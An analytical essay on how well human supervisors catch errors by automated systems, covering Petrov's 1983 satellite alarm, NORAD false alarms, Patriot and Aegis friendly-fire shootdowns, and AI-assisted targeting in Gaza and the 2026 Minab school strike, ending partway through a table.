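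Over 10 million such nights, there would be 100 attacks, one of which would look like five missiles, and about 10,000 false alarms that also showed five missiles. When an officer saw five missiles on the screen, the attack would therefore be real about once in 10,000 times, however high the reliability rating on the display.

The next table keeps the 1 per cent fixed and varies the other two assumptions.

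| Chance of an attack that night | Chance of such a false alarm | Chance that the alert is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 11 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 10 in 11 |

Someone who both expected a war and trusted the satellites would have had good reason to believe the alert. Fear of an attack without trust in the satellites is not enough, as the second row shows. Petrov's own estimate of 50-50 is hard to reproduce. With a false-alarm chance of 1 in 1,000, that estimate would require about a 1 in 11 chance, before the alert, of an attack that night. He may have meant only that he did not know whether the alert was real.

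American records give some idea of how common false indications were. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, examined warnings handled by the US-Canadian North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD). From January 1979 to June 1980, duty officers held 147 conferences about detections that might have threatened North America, roughly two a week. NORAD spokesmen estimated that computers and communications equipment also produced false data two or three times a year, about a 1 in 150 chance on any day. Most such errors would look less alarming than five missiles, and the Soviet system was different, but 1 in 1,000 does not seem too high for equipment in its first year. No comparable record exists for the chance of an attack.

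With the figures in the first row, the alarm is false 9,999 times in 10,000. By the override rule, dismissing it is right unless the loss from dismissing a real attack is more than 10,000 times the loss from passing on a false alarm. Both losses depend on how the people higher up would have responded. If they would have waited for the radars, passing on a false alarm would have done little harm, and dismissing a real attack would have taken away only about half of their warning time.

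### The NORAD false alarms

On 9 November 1979, American screens showed a full-scale Soviet attack. According to the National Security Archive's briefing *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the software somehow got into the live warning display. Engineers could not reproduce the failure. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, which the briefing calls a distortion. In memoirs quoted in the briefing, Robert Gates, later defence secretary, wrote that President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was told by phone that 2,200 missiles were on their way and was a minute from calling the president when he learned that other warning systems showed no launches.

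Petrov's reasoning from the number of missiles would have failed in the 1979 NORAD false alarm, and might even have led him to believe the attack was real. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* describes the display as having the unmistakable signature of an all-out attack. Comparing the display with the sensors exposed the error. Defense Secretary Harold Brown's report to Carter, in Odom, Brzezinski and Brown's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), explains that the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing, although the display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles in flight. Officers at two other command posts, which received sensor data directly, noticed such discrepancies within a minute.

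According to Brown, a conference of officers then judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alert. But according to the headline of another National Security Archive posting, NORAD concluded that an attack was under way eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles. Brown also told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated, but the Union of Concerned Scientists says bomber crews went to their planes. At least ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president on board.

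A faulty chip worth 46 cents caused the alarm of 3 June 1980. NORAD constantly tested its lines to the other command posts by sending messages in the format of a real attack warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s. At Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, the display showed two missiles and, 18 seconds later, more. The staff phoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, while bomber crews started their engines as a precaution.

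Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts recognised the error within minutes because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the sequence of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. Any trained officer with access to the separate sources could have made the same comparison without a hunch or unusual courage, and several did so at once. A lone officer with one new satellite system and radars that could not yet detect anything had much less to compare.

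The cross-checks also had gaps. Until June 1980, NORAD's staff could not see what their computers were sending to the other command posts, and the duty officer at Strategic Air Command had instructions to alert the bombers at any indication of an attack. Afterwards, NORAD added a display of outgoing messages, and new instructions usually required the duty officer to compare NORAD's data with the sensors' data before alerting the bombers. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, puts the cost of a separate site for testing software at $16 million. The Soviet Union apparently made a similar repair after 1983. Forden and colleagues report that it began using a satellite in a different orbit as a backup, so that at least one of the two satellites would always have a view free of reflections.

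Opinions differ on how dangerous the American alarms were. Hart and Goldwater denied that the United States had come close to nuclear war in June 1980. GAO told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". According to the National Security Archive's summary of his criticism, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the outcome could have been worse if the alarms had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. He seems right, since either event would have made a false display easier to believe.

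### Remembered for being right

People remember Petrov because the alarm was false. If the missiles had been real, the same decision would have halved his country's warning time, and people might now cite him as an example of why officers should follow instructions. Petrov told the BBC that his colleagues were professional soldiers who would have raised the alarm, and that "they were lucky it was me". In a 2004 interview quoted in Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*, he said that foreigners exaggerated his heroism.

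The base rate strengthens this objection. On the illustrative figures, an officer who can always tell a real attack from a false alarm would respond to 9,999 in 10,000 five-missile alerts exactly as would an officer who dismisses them all without checking. Petrov's one correct dismissal is therefore almost no evidence of which kind of officer he was.

Only one of Petrov's reasons distinguished a false alarm from a real attack, which was that a real attack would involve far more missiles. His distrust of the new system would have applied equally to a genuine alert, and so would the silence of the radars in the first few minutes. A real attack would also have passed the 28 or 29 checks, or at least the designers intended it to. By the argument about numbers, Petrov should have reported an attack if the screen had shown hundreds of missiles. That argument would have failed against a real attack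 that began with a handful of missiles, perhaps aimed at the leadership.

Petrov may still have decided well, despite this objection. Dismissing five-missile alerts will be wrong when one is real, but it can be the best policy available if real ones are rare enough and the radars provide a second chance to detect an attack. But his case does not support a general rule that supervisors should trust their doubts. Evaluating that rule would also require cases in which officers dismissed real alarms, and there are none in nuclear warning. Such cases exist in fields with frequent alarms, but they seldom become well known.

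In 1980, Hart and Goldwater wrote that the controllers had dealt well with false data, but asked whether they could have handled a real attack that arrived just after it. A warning centre cannot answer this neglected question by studying false alarms. It would have to mix realistic simulated attacks with simulated faults, and count both how often its officers missed the attacks and how often they caught the faults.

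## Air defence crews with seconds to intervene

In Petrov's case, the Soviet Union had a second warning system and about half an hour before a missile could land. An air defence crew may have a minute to either fire or let the object on their screen arrive. In spring 2003, American Patriot missile crews shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard, although the ship's sensors were working correctly.

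### How Patriot decides to fire

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station for the crew, and missile launchers. The radar follows each object it detects, and the computer classifies the resulting track by its flight path and other features. It may label the track an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery also sends a coded identification friend or foe (IFF) radio signal, which equipment on friendly aircraft answers automatically. A missing reply could mean an enemy missile or a friendly aircraft with broken equipment.

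*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two modes, and the next step depends on which one is in use. John Hawley is a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s.

| Stage | Semi-automatic mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting and classifying | Radar and computer | Radar and computer |
| Adding outside information | Crew | Crew, if they have time |
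| Launching | Only if the operator authorises it | Unless the operator halts it |
| After launch | Operator can abort the missile | Operator can abort the missile |

Operators are in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode. Hawley's main complaint about automatic mode is that it is mostly all-or-none, so operators have few chances to influence a decision as it develops.

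A contractor's engineer told Hawley that Patriot's logic came from Safeguard, an early 1970s system for stopping nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more cluttered and misidentification is more likely. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because shooting down a ballistic missile is too fast and complicated for a person to approve each step. Some anecdotal reports described close calls with friendly aircraft, but Hawley writes that the Army came home full of confidence in automatic mode.

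### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq had just begun its descent towards an air base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile was coming directly at them. They interrogated the track for identification friend or foe (IFF), received no reply and fired in self-defence, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator instantly.

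The British board of inquiry estimated that the crew had about one minute to decide (Ministry of Defence, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, 2004). It found two main reasons for the false classification. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so they were broad enough to include a descending Tornado. The aircraft's IFF had passed a ground check before the flight but had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the cockpit instruments may not have shown.

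The crew's obvious check, interrogating the track, gave them little new information because the computer had already counted the missing reply as evidence of a missile. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted IFF code, which the battery had not loaded. The board thought that having this code would have made the accident less likely, though it would not have helped if the power failure had disabled all the Tornado's IFF equipment.

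The crew could not get most of the independent evidence available outside the battery, because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they could contact their battalion only by radio through a neighbouring unit. The board thought a fuller picture of the airspace would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft that had no working IFF.

The crew could also have waited. As the Tornado's path changed, the system would probably have reclassified it. But waiting is dangerous if the missile is real, because the missile is aimed at the crew's own radar. Their instructors had also trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation found the crew had followed the rules of engagement. The British board agreed, but criticised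 the rules as not robust enough to protect a misclassified aircraft.

It is not entirely clear whether the crew were in the loop or on it. The Ministry of Defence writes that the crew launched the missile, which suggests they approved it, but Hawley blames both 2003 losses on the way the Army used automatic mode.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, which in effect put a person back in the loop, because nothing could fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready.

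On 2 April, according to Hawley, electromagnetic interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters, intending only to prepare, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." But the battalion's batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The director had either not known about the automatic mode or forgotten it in the rush. The missile was a PAC-3, which switches on its own seeker as it nears its target. It found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

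NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* gives a different account of the official findings, in which two Patriot batteries mistook White's aircraft for an Iraqi missile and soldiers violated standard launch procedures. The published summary did not explain either point. If the crew misidentified a real aircraft, better IFF might have saved it, but if interference created the track, there was no aircraft to identify and only a comparison with another sensor could have exposed the error.

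Hawley gives no figure for the time available, though he notes that ballistic missile engagements often leave too little time to ask the Air Force for permission. The crew could still have aborted the missile in flight. An Army board decided that there was enough evidence to abort it and recommended a reprimand for the director. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. His objection is persuasive if his account of the order is right, because a director who thinks the launchers are only getting ready has no reason to look for a launch to stop.

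The standby arrangement failed because returning a launcher to ready both prepared it and, in automatic mode, authorised it to fire. Adding a separate "fire" command would have given the director the second look that commanders wanted.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, reviewed Patriot's performance in the whole campaign and judged the missile defence a substantial success. Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage. In the same 30 days coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, which the board summarised as a ratio of 4,000 friendly aircraft to one enemy missile.

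If each of the roughly 60 batteries in the field could have seen all 41,000 flights, there would have been about 2.5 million possible sightings of friendly aircraft. Two wrong engagements in 2.5 million is an error rate below one in a million. Yet Hawley counts 11 engagements in all, two of them against friendly aircraft, so 18 per cent of engagements were wrong. The two rates differ because friendly aircraft far outnumbered missiles. Crews could have accurately described their system as almost never wrong and still had good reason to doubt it when it reported a missile.

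That doubt would not have justified overriding every engagement. Overriding all of them would have saved two aircraft but let nine missiles through, at a time when commanders feared chemical warheads. By the override rule, this would have been worthwhile only if each missile that got through did less than two-ninths of the harm of losing an aircraft. The crews needed a way to separate good alerts from bad ones, and the type of alert may have been a clue. The Tornado was the only one of the 11 targets classified as an anti-radiation missile. One case cannot establish an error rate, but the British board similarly argued that the classification criteria should have reflected the known threat from Iraq.

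Crews were poorly prepared to make such distinctions. Hawley reports that after 1991 the Army used less experienced operating crews and trained them less. Courses concentrated on the rote drills needed to qualify for duty, and taught crews to trust the system without question. The British board found that training had covered generic threats and neglected false alarms. In 2004 the general in charge described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic" and asked how to make crews vigilant.

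Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, regardless of its formal rules on human control. He is no longer sure what adequate training would be, and thinks it may be unreasonable to expect reliable supervision of a complex automated system. His account partly vindicates his own warnings in a 1992 paper, which the Army ignored. But the British board and the Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions about misplaced trust. Hawley does not oppose automation, and writes that operators who supervise too closely could be overwhelmed by a large salvo of ballistic missiles.

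### The Vincennes

The cruiser Vincennes carried Aegis, a naval system that combines a long-range radar with computers, displays and missiles. On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's military also used. Seven minutes later the Vincennes shot it down. Captain Will Rogers gave the order. He was in the loop, meaning that the missiles would not have launched without his decision.

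In his endorsement of the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that Aegis had performed as designed and collected accurate data. Aegis was never meant to identify types of aircraft, which was left to human judgement. Early on, an operator picked up an IFF signal associated with Iranian F-14 fighters and announced the contact as an F-14. The signal may have come from another aircraft, because the operator had to move the area of interrogation by hand to keep it on the airliner. One officer suggested the contact might be commercial, but nobody else disputed the label.

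Rogers learned of the possible threat less than five minutes before he had to decide. The contact was approaching at five or six miles a minute, and he wanted to act before it came much closer than ten miles. The altitude reports reaching him were correct until the contact was about 15 miles away. Then a crew member reported that it was descending, and three others believed the same, though perhaps not independently. The contact was climbing, and was above 13,000 feet when the ship fired. Only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire.

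The inquiry could not explain the mistake. *The Vicennes incident* examines one proposal, that the crew confused the computer's track numbers for Flight 655 and another aircraft. An operator who looked up the wrong number would have read the other aircraft's altitude. The crew's expectations may also have contributed. They had received warnings of an unusual attack around the Fourth of July and were already under threat from the gunboats. Like a Soviet officer who expected war in 1983, they had reasons to find an attack plausible before they examined the contact.

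This error was nearly the reverse of automation bias, because the crew accepted one another's reports over accurate data from the machine. Crowe doubted that the altitude report was decisive, and maintained that Rogers had no other prudent course, given what he believed. However, Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]* reports that another American warship, USS Sides, judged the same aircraft non-hostile seconds before the launch. A crew could therefore judge the aircraft correctly in the time available, at least under less pressure.

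The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Crowe first told the public the airliner was diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet. The false report of a descent was still uncorrected at a briefing after the event, so it is easy to see how it went uncorrected for half a minute in the ship's control room.

### What changed afterwards

The remedies for the Vincennes concentrated on how people received the data. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci said the Navy would modify the displays on Aegis cruisers and test operators' psychological readiness for combat. Crowe wanted designers to consider showing the word "ascending" or "descending" on the large screen, so that officers would not have to work out the trend from successive numbers. He also wanted a senior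 officer to confirm any important report that arrived just before firing. This check would have caught the false report of a descent if the officer had looked at the data instead of just asking the same people.

After Patriot shot down a second friendly aircraft in 2003, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. This prevented further mistakes, but it also largely removed Patriot from the war, because a ballistic missile can land before permission to fire arrives. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. Hawley reported in 2017 that the Air Force still held the authority to fire.

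He credits the Army with accepting that the system can be wrong. The Army added oversight to the chain of command, included incidents like those of 2003 in its training, and taught crews how to query a classification. But training was not much longer, and operators still changed jobs before they became proficient. Similar incidents still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when events did not follow the script. The Defense Science Board had also asked for displays and software that would give operators more control over major actions.

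The Defense Science Board urged the military to fix its encrypted IFF, which had performed poorly in many exercises before the war, and to set up safe corridors for returning aircraft. The commander of the RAF's Strike Command recommended that every aircraft test its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning respond to every type of IFF failure. The warning change directly addresses the weakness on 23 March, because the RAF already had procedures for flying without IFF but the crew did not know they needed them.

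Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who wrote the preface to Hawley's paper, contrasts Patriot and Aegis in his book *Army of None* (2018). He argues that Patriot crews in 2003 had surrendered their judgement to the machine, whereas Aegis commanders use automation to carry out decisions they have already made about what the ship may engage and when. Setting these risk limits in the hours before an engagement is sensible, but it still relies on correctly identifying friendly tracks.

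### The USS Gettysburg and the cases of 2026

On the night of 21 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy F/A-18s that had been misidentified as anti-ship missiles, a mistake much like Patriot's. The jets were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman, which the cruiser was protecting in the Red Sea from drones and missiles launched by the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. The crew of the first jet ejected before the missile hit. The second missile passed a plane-length or two behind its target.

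Investigators attributed the shots to the captain's decision, so a person was again in the loop. They called the decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" and criticised the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*. The ship's IFF had failed repeatedly during the deployment, as had Link 16, the network ships and aircraft use to share their positions. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the people on watch did not know the IFF was down. They therefore had no reason to discount the missing replies. The cruiser had also reduced its radar coverage until shortly before the firing so that a helicopter could land, and the radar aircraft overhead also had problems.

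Observers on the Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed, so an unidentified object flying towards the carrier looked like a missile. The carrier could have corrected them, but the two ships had little practice working together. The Gettysburg had spent seven of the 45 days before the incident with the strike group. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists among the causes this lack of joint training and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that crew members did not challenge the decision firmly enough.

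The attempt to stop the firing was also too slow. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a voice on the radio calling, "Stop shooting at us." Information about a possible mistake spread, but the battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. The Gettysburg had launched both missiles within about a minute, so a cease-fire after five could not have protected either jet. The cruiser had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it. Everyone involved had the authority and equipment to speak up, but an override that takes five minutes is far too slow to pass the time test.

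The Navy told The War Zone that the IFF fault affected other types of ship, and that it had spent more than $55 million fixing deficiencies in Aegis. It also started 15 training initiatives. More than 30 of its surface ships had taken part in the fighting, but a failure rate cannot be calculated from the Gettysburg's error without a count of the friendly aircraft those ships correctly left alone. The investigation shows that faulty identification, missing shared data and misplaced trust, which the inquiries of 2004 and 2005 had described, could still combine to bring down a friendly aircraft two decades later.

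Two friendly-fire incidents in 2026 are harder to use as evidence about crews supervising automated batteries. On 1 March three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed Kuwaiti air defences. Days later, The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) relayed an unconfirmed report that a single Kuwaiti fighter had fired all three missiles. If so, the case mainly concerns a pilot's judgement. The same applies to an American F-16 lost near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December. Slayton's *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (2026) reports the military's preliminary finding that another US aircraft targeted it by mistake, and the full investigation is still under way.

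## AI-assisted target lists in Gaza and Iran

People who plan air strikes should have much more time to catch a mistake than air defence crews, who react to objects already flying towards them. The planners choose what to attack, and many of their targets are buildings that will still be there a week later. But the Israeli and American militaries now use software that recommends targets far faster than their staff could find them unaided. A person still has to approve each strike, and so is formally in the loop. That person's chance of catching a mistake depends on how many recommendations they handle and what else they can find out about each one.

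### From raw data to a recommended target

The US military's main system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, built by the American software company Palantir. It is part of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that trained algorithms to recognise objects in drone video. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes staff planning a strike by clicking and dragging within a single program, which reduces hours or days of work to minutes. The table divides the process into stages, and its right-hand column is an interpretation.

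| Stage | What the software does | How an error can get in |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion | Combines satellite images, radar, drone video and written intelligence | One of the sources is out of date |
| Detection | Marks objects, such as vehicles, in the images | It marks the wrong object or misses one |
| Recommendation | Suggests possible targets | It detects the object correctly, but the object is harmless |
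| Ranking and planning | Helps staff set priorities and choose munitions | A high rank makes a weak case look strong |
| Approval | Shows the result to a person | The person sees only what the software shows |

The US military has also connected Maven to Claude, Anthropic's large language model, which scans and summarises documents. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that Claude does not directly create targets but helps to identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers. But according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran in February 2026. The difference matters for supervision because an officer still has to build the case for striking a point of interest but only has to accept a suggested target.

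A 2019 strike in Syria shows how a correct detection can lead to a bad decision. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) retells the incident from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. During the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven correctly detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, but people still had to establish who was in it. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and tore off the arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

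Accuracy figures for such systems usually measure only object detection. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data published in 2024 in which Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent. Image recognition has improved since then, so the gap may have closed. Even perfect detection would not establish whether a building that looks like a barracks is still used as one.

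### When approving becomes monitoring

However many recommendations arrive, an approver who does nothing still blocks the strike, but a high volume can weaken the approver's attention. If an officer receives 200 recommendations in a shift and has found nearly all earlier ones sound, reading every file in full would seem wasteful. The officer instead skims each file and clicks "approve" if nothing looks odd. This is monitoring work, and the officer's vigilance will decline as a monitor's does. Refusing a target may also take more effort than approving it, since a commander in a hurry is more likely to ask for reasons for a refusal. Approval then becomes the default in practice, even though the rules still require the officer to act before a strike can proceed.

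The time an approver spends on each target and the share they refuse would help show how carefully a particular unit reviews recommendations. A refusal rate near zero could mean that approvers aren't checking carefully or that the recommendations are excellent. Adding known bad targets to the queue during exercises would show which explanation is right.

### Lavender

The best-known claim that approval had become a formality comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published an investigation by Yuval Abraham, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. By their account, a system called Lavender scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. It learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then looked for the same characteristics in everyone else. Belonging to a chat group with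 a known militant or changing phones often could raise a person's score. Early in the war that began in October 2023, Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people.

The officers said the army allowed wide use of Lavender after staff checked several hundred of its names by hand and found about 90 per cent correct. From then on, one source spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. Nobody had to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the system had chosen that person.

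The kind of error matters as much as the time spent on each check. Some of the people marked wrongly had the same name as a militant, and others were using a phone that a militant had once owned. Checking that the target is male would catch the occasional woman on the list, but not a man misidentified in either of these ways. If the error rate in the sample held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were listed wrongly, and a 20-second check would have left most of the men among them on the list.

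The override rule compares the chance of an error with the harm from each possible mistake. If there is a 10 per cent chance that a name is wrong, approving it without further checks is justified only if killing the wrong person is less than nine times as bad as sparing a real militant for now. Few people would accept that, particularly as bombing a home can also kill the family and neighbours. The officers could also have checked further. A suspected low-ranking militant at home is seldom as urgent as a missile a minute away, so the shortage of time came mainly from the pace the army had chosen.

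The Israeli military rejected this account. It denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it may attack. It said analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the conditions of international law and the army's own rules.

The army described what its procedures require and the officers described what they did, so the two accounts could both be accurate. The officers' account is detailed and comes from several people, but they were anonymous, and no outside body has published the records needed to check it. A log of how long reviewers spent on each name and how many they refused would settle much of the dispute.

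### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood next to a naval base, on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Most public information about the targeting decision comes from leaks and from news organisations summarising each other's reports of them, so parts of the following reconstruction may be wrong.

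The building had visibly changed use years earlier. A fence separating the school from the base went up between 2013 and 2016, according to Gizmodo's *Outdated targeting data blamed for strike on Iranian school*, which draws on The New York Times. A 2018 satellite image showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings, according to Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026). The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* reported that the school also had its own website.

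American records still classified the building as a naval facility. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. But nobody had linked that tool to MIDB, the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Other staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating its entry. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule.

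There should have been two more chances to catch the error. Albergotti's sources said human reviewers normally confirm planned targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike and, if they notice something odd, can ask for computer vision software to compare old and new satellite images. The second was target vetting, a separate, optional check of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign. It is unclear whether Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, requested the image comparison or the vetting.

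Parents had about 30 minutes' notice or less that the school was closing because war had begun, according to testimony collected by the monitoring group Airwars (2026). Many had not yet arrived when the first missile hit, and a teacher who survived said the second came less than a minute later. Airwars has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or under. The local prosecutor put the total at 156. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran put it at more than 150, including about 120 children, in its September report A/HRC/63/61, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026).

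The missiles apparently hit the building the planners had aimed at. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026) quotes the UN mission's finding that "the building of the school was the intended point of impact". This is consistent with reports that the naval base was the target if the planners believed the school building was part of the base.

The mission also found that the United States had relied on intelligence, absent from the earlier accounts, suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and had not adequately verified it, according to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). Albergotti's sources, by contrast, thought the compound had probably been on a target list that the military had compiled over decades. Both could be true if a report about the commander moved an old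 target up the list. The planners would then have had a new reason to strike, but they would not have learned from the report what the building was now used for.

The mission concluded that the United States had acted recklessly and that the attack was a war crime. Lotz (2026), in *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*, reports that the mission tried to meet American officials but got no response. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress in May that the attack "correlated" with an American strike. President Trump said in June that nobody had done it on purpose.

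The intervention window at Minab lasted more than six years, measured from the analyst's note in 2019, compared with about one minute for the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. The extra time did not help because the people who approved the strike did not know that anyone had seen a sign of an error.

### Two accounts of the cause

In March 2026, officials and former officers mostly blamed people for the error. The New York Times reported on 11 March that officials thought new technology was unlikely to have caused it and suspected a common human mistake. A week later, Albergotti's sources blamed the analysts who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs to build target lists. Albergotti argued that AI would probably not have made this error, because a closer look at the images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school.

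In September, Bloomberg reported the views of officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry. Erfan, whose newsletter is openly partisan, summarises three failures from that report: outdated intelligence, staff cuts, and overreliance on Maven under time pressure. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian harm official reviewed the Minab site. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it did not. The headline that the Pentagon "blames AI" therefore overstates what the article says.

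Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" or for identifying gaps in intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. If so, nobody was doing the job those staff members thought Maven was doing. They took the absence of a warning as reassurance, and do not seem to have been following bad advice from the machine. Relying on the absence of a warning is the form of automation bias that leads to errors of omission, and it is especially risky when the warning function does not exist.

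The March and September accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. The March account mainly explains how people, over many years, put the wrong label in the database and left it there. The September account also explains why nobody removed it in the final days. People who accept both accounts could still disagree about the remedy. Those who see the label as the main problem would have the military repair its databases, while those who blame misplaced trust in Maven would have it tell approvers exactly what the software does and does not check.

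Both accounts rest largely on unnamed officials, who may have had reasons to shift the blame. Human error was a convenient explanation for supporters of military AI in March, and by September blaming the software may have suited people whose own checks had failed. The complete inquiry might show how much each failure contributed. Egypt Independent reports that the Pentagon gave the inquiry to a general outside Central Command. It also reports that, according to members of Congress, the general submitted a first version in April and Central Command held on to it. In a letter of 13 July, the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) and others demanded the complete, unredacted investigation. The Pentagon had not released its findings as of 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

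### More time or better information

O'Connor reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign in Iran, and 13,000 within a month. The volume test compares the time needed to review these targets with the staff available. One person spending 20 seconds on each target, the pace described for Lavender, could approve 1,000 in under six hours, but would need 500 hours at 30 minutes each.

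Five hundred hours of review, spread over the two days before the strikes, would have needed about 31 reviewers working eight hours a day. At the same half an hour per target, reviewing 13,000 targets in a month takes 6,500 hours, or 27 people working eight hours every day. The real workload would have been larger, because reviewers also have to read the files of targets they reject, but an organisation with thousands of people in intelligence could still have found the staff. Central Command's one remaining civilian harm specialist, working 24 hours without a break, would have had 86 seconds for each of the first 1,000 targets.

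It is not known how long reviewers spent on the Minab file, or how many software-suggested targets were struck. Steven Feldstein, a former US official quoted by O'Connor, was speaking about such systems in general when he said that operators have exceedingly little time to review the intelligence behind a strike.

Giving the reviewers more time with the same file would not have been enough. In the invented example below, 20 of 1,000 recommended targets are wrong. Fifteen have a mistake that a reviewer can find in the file, such as coordinates that do not match the photograph. The files for the other five are consistent but out of date.

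| Review of 1,000 targets | Hours of work | Mistakes in the file caught (of 15) | Outdated files caught (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds on the file | 5.6 | 3 | 0 |
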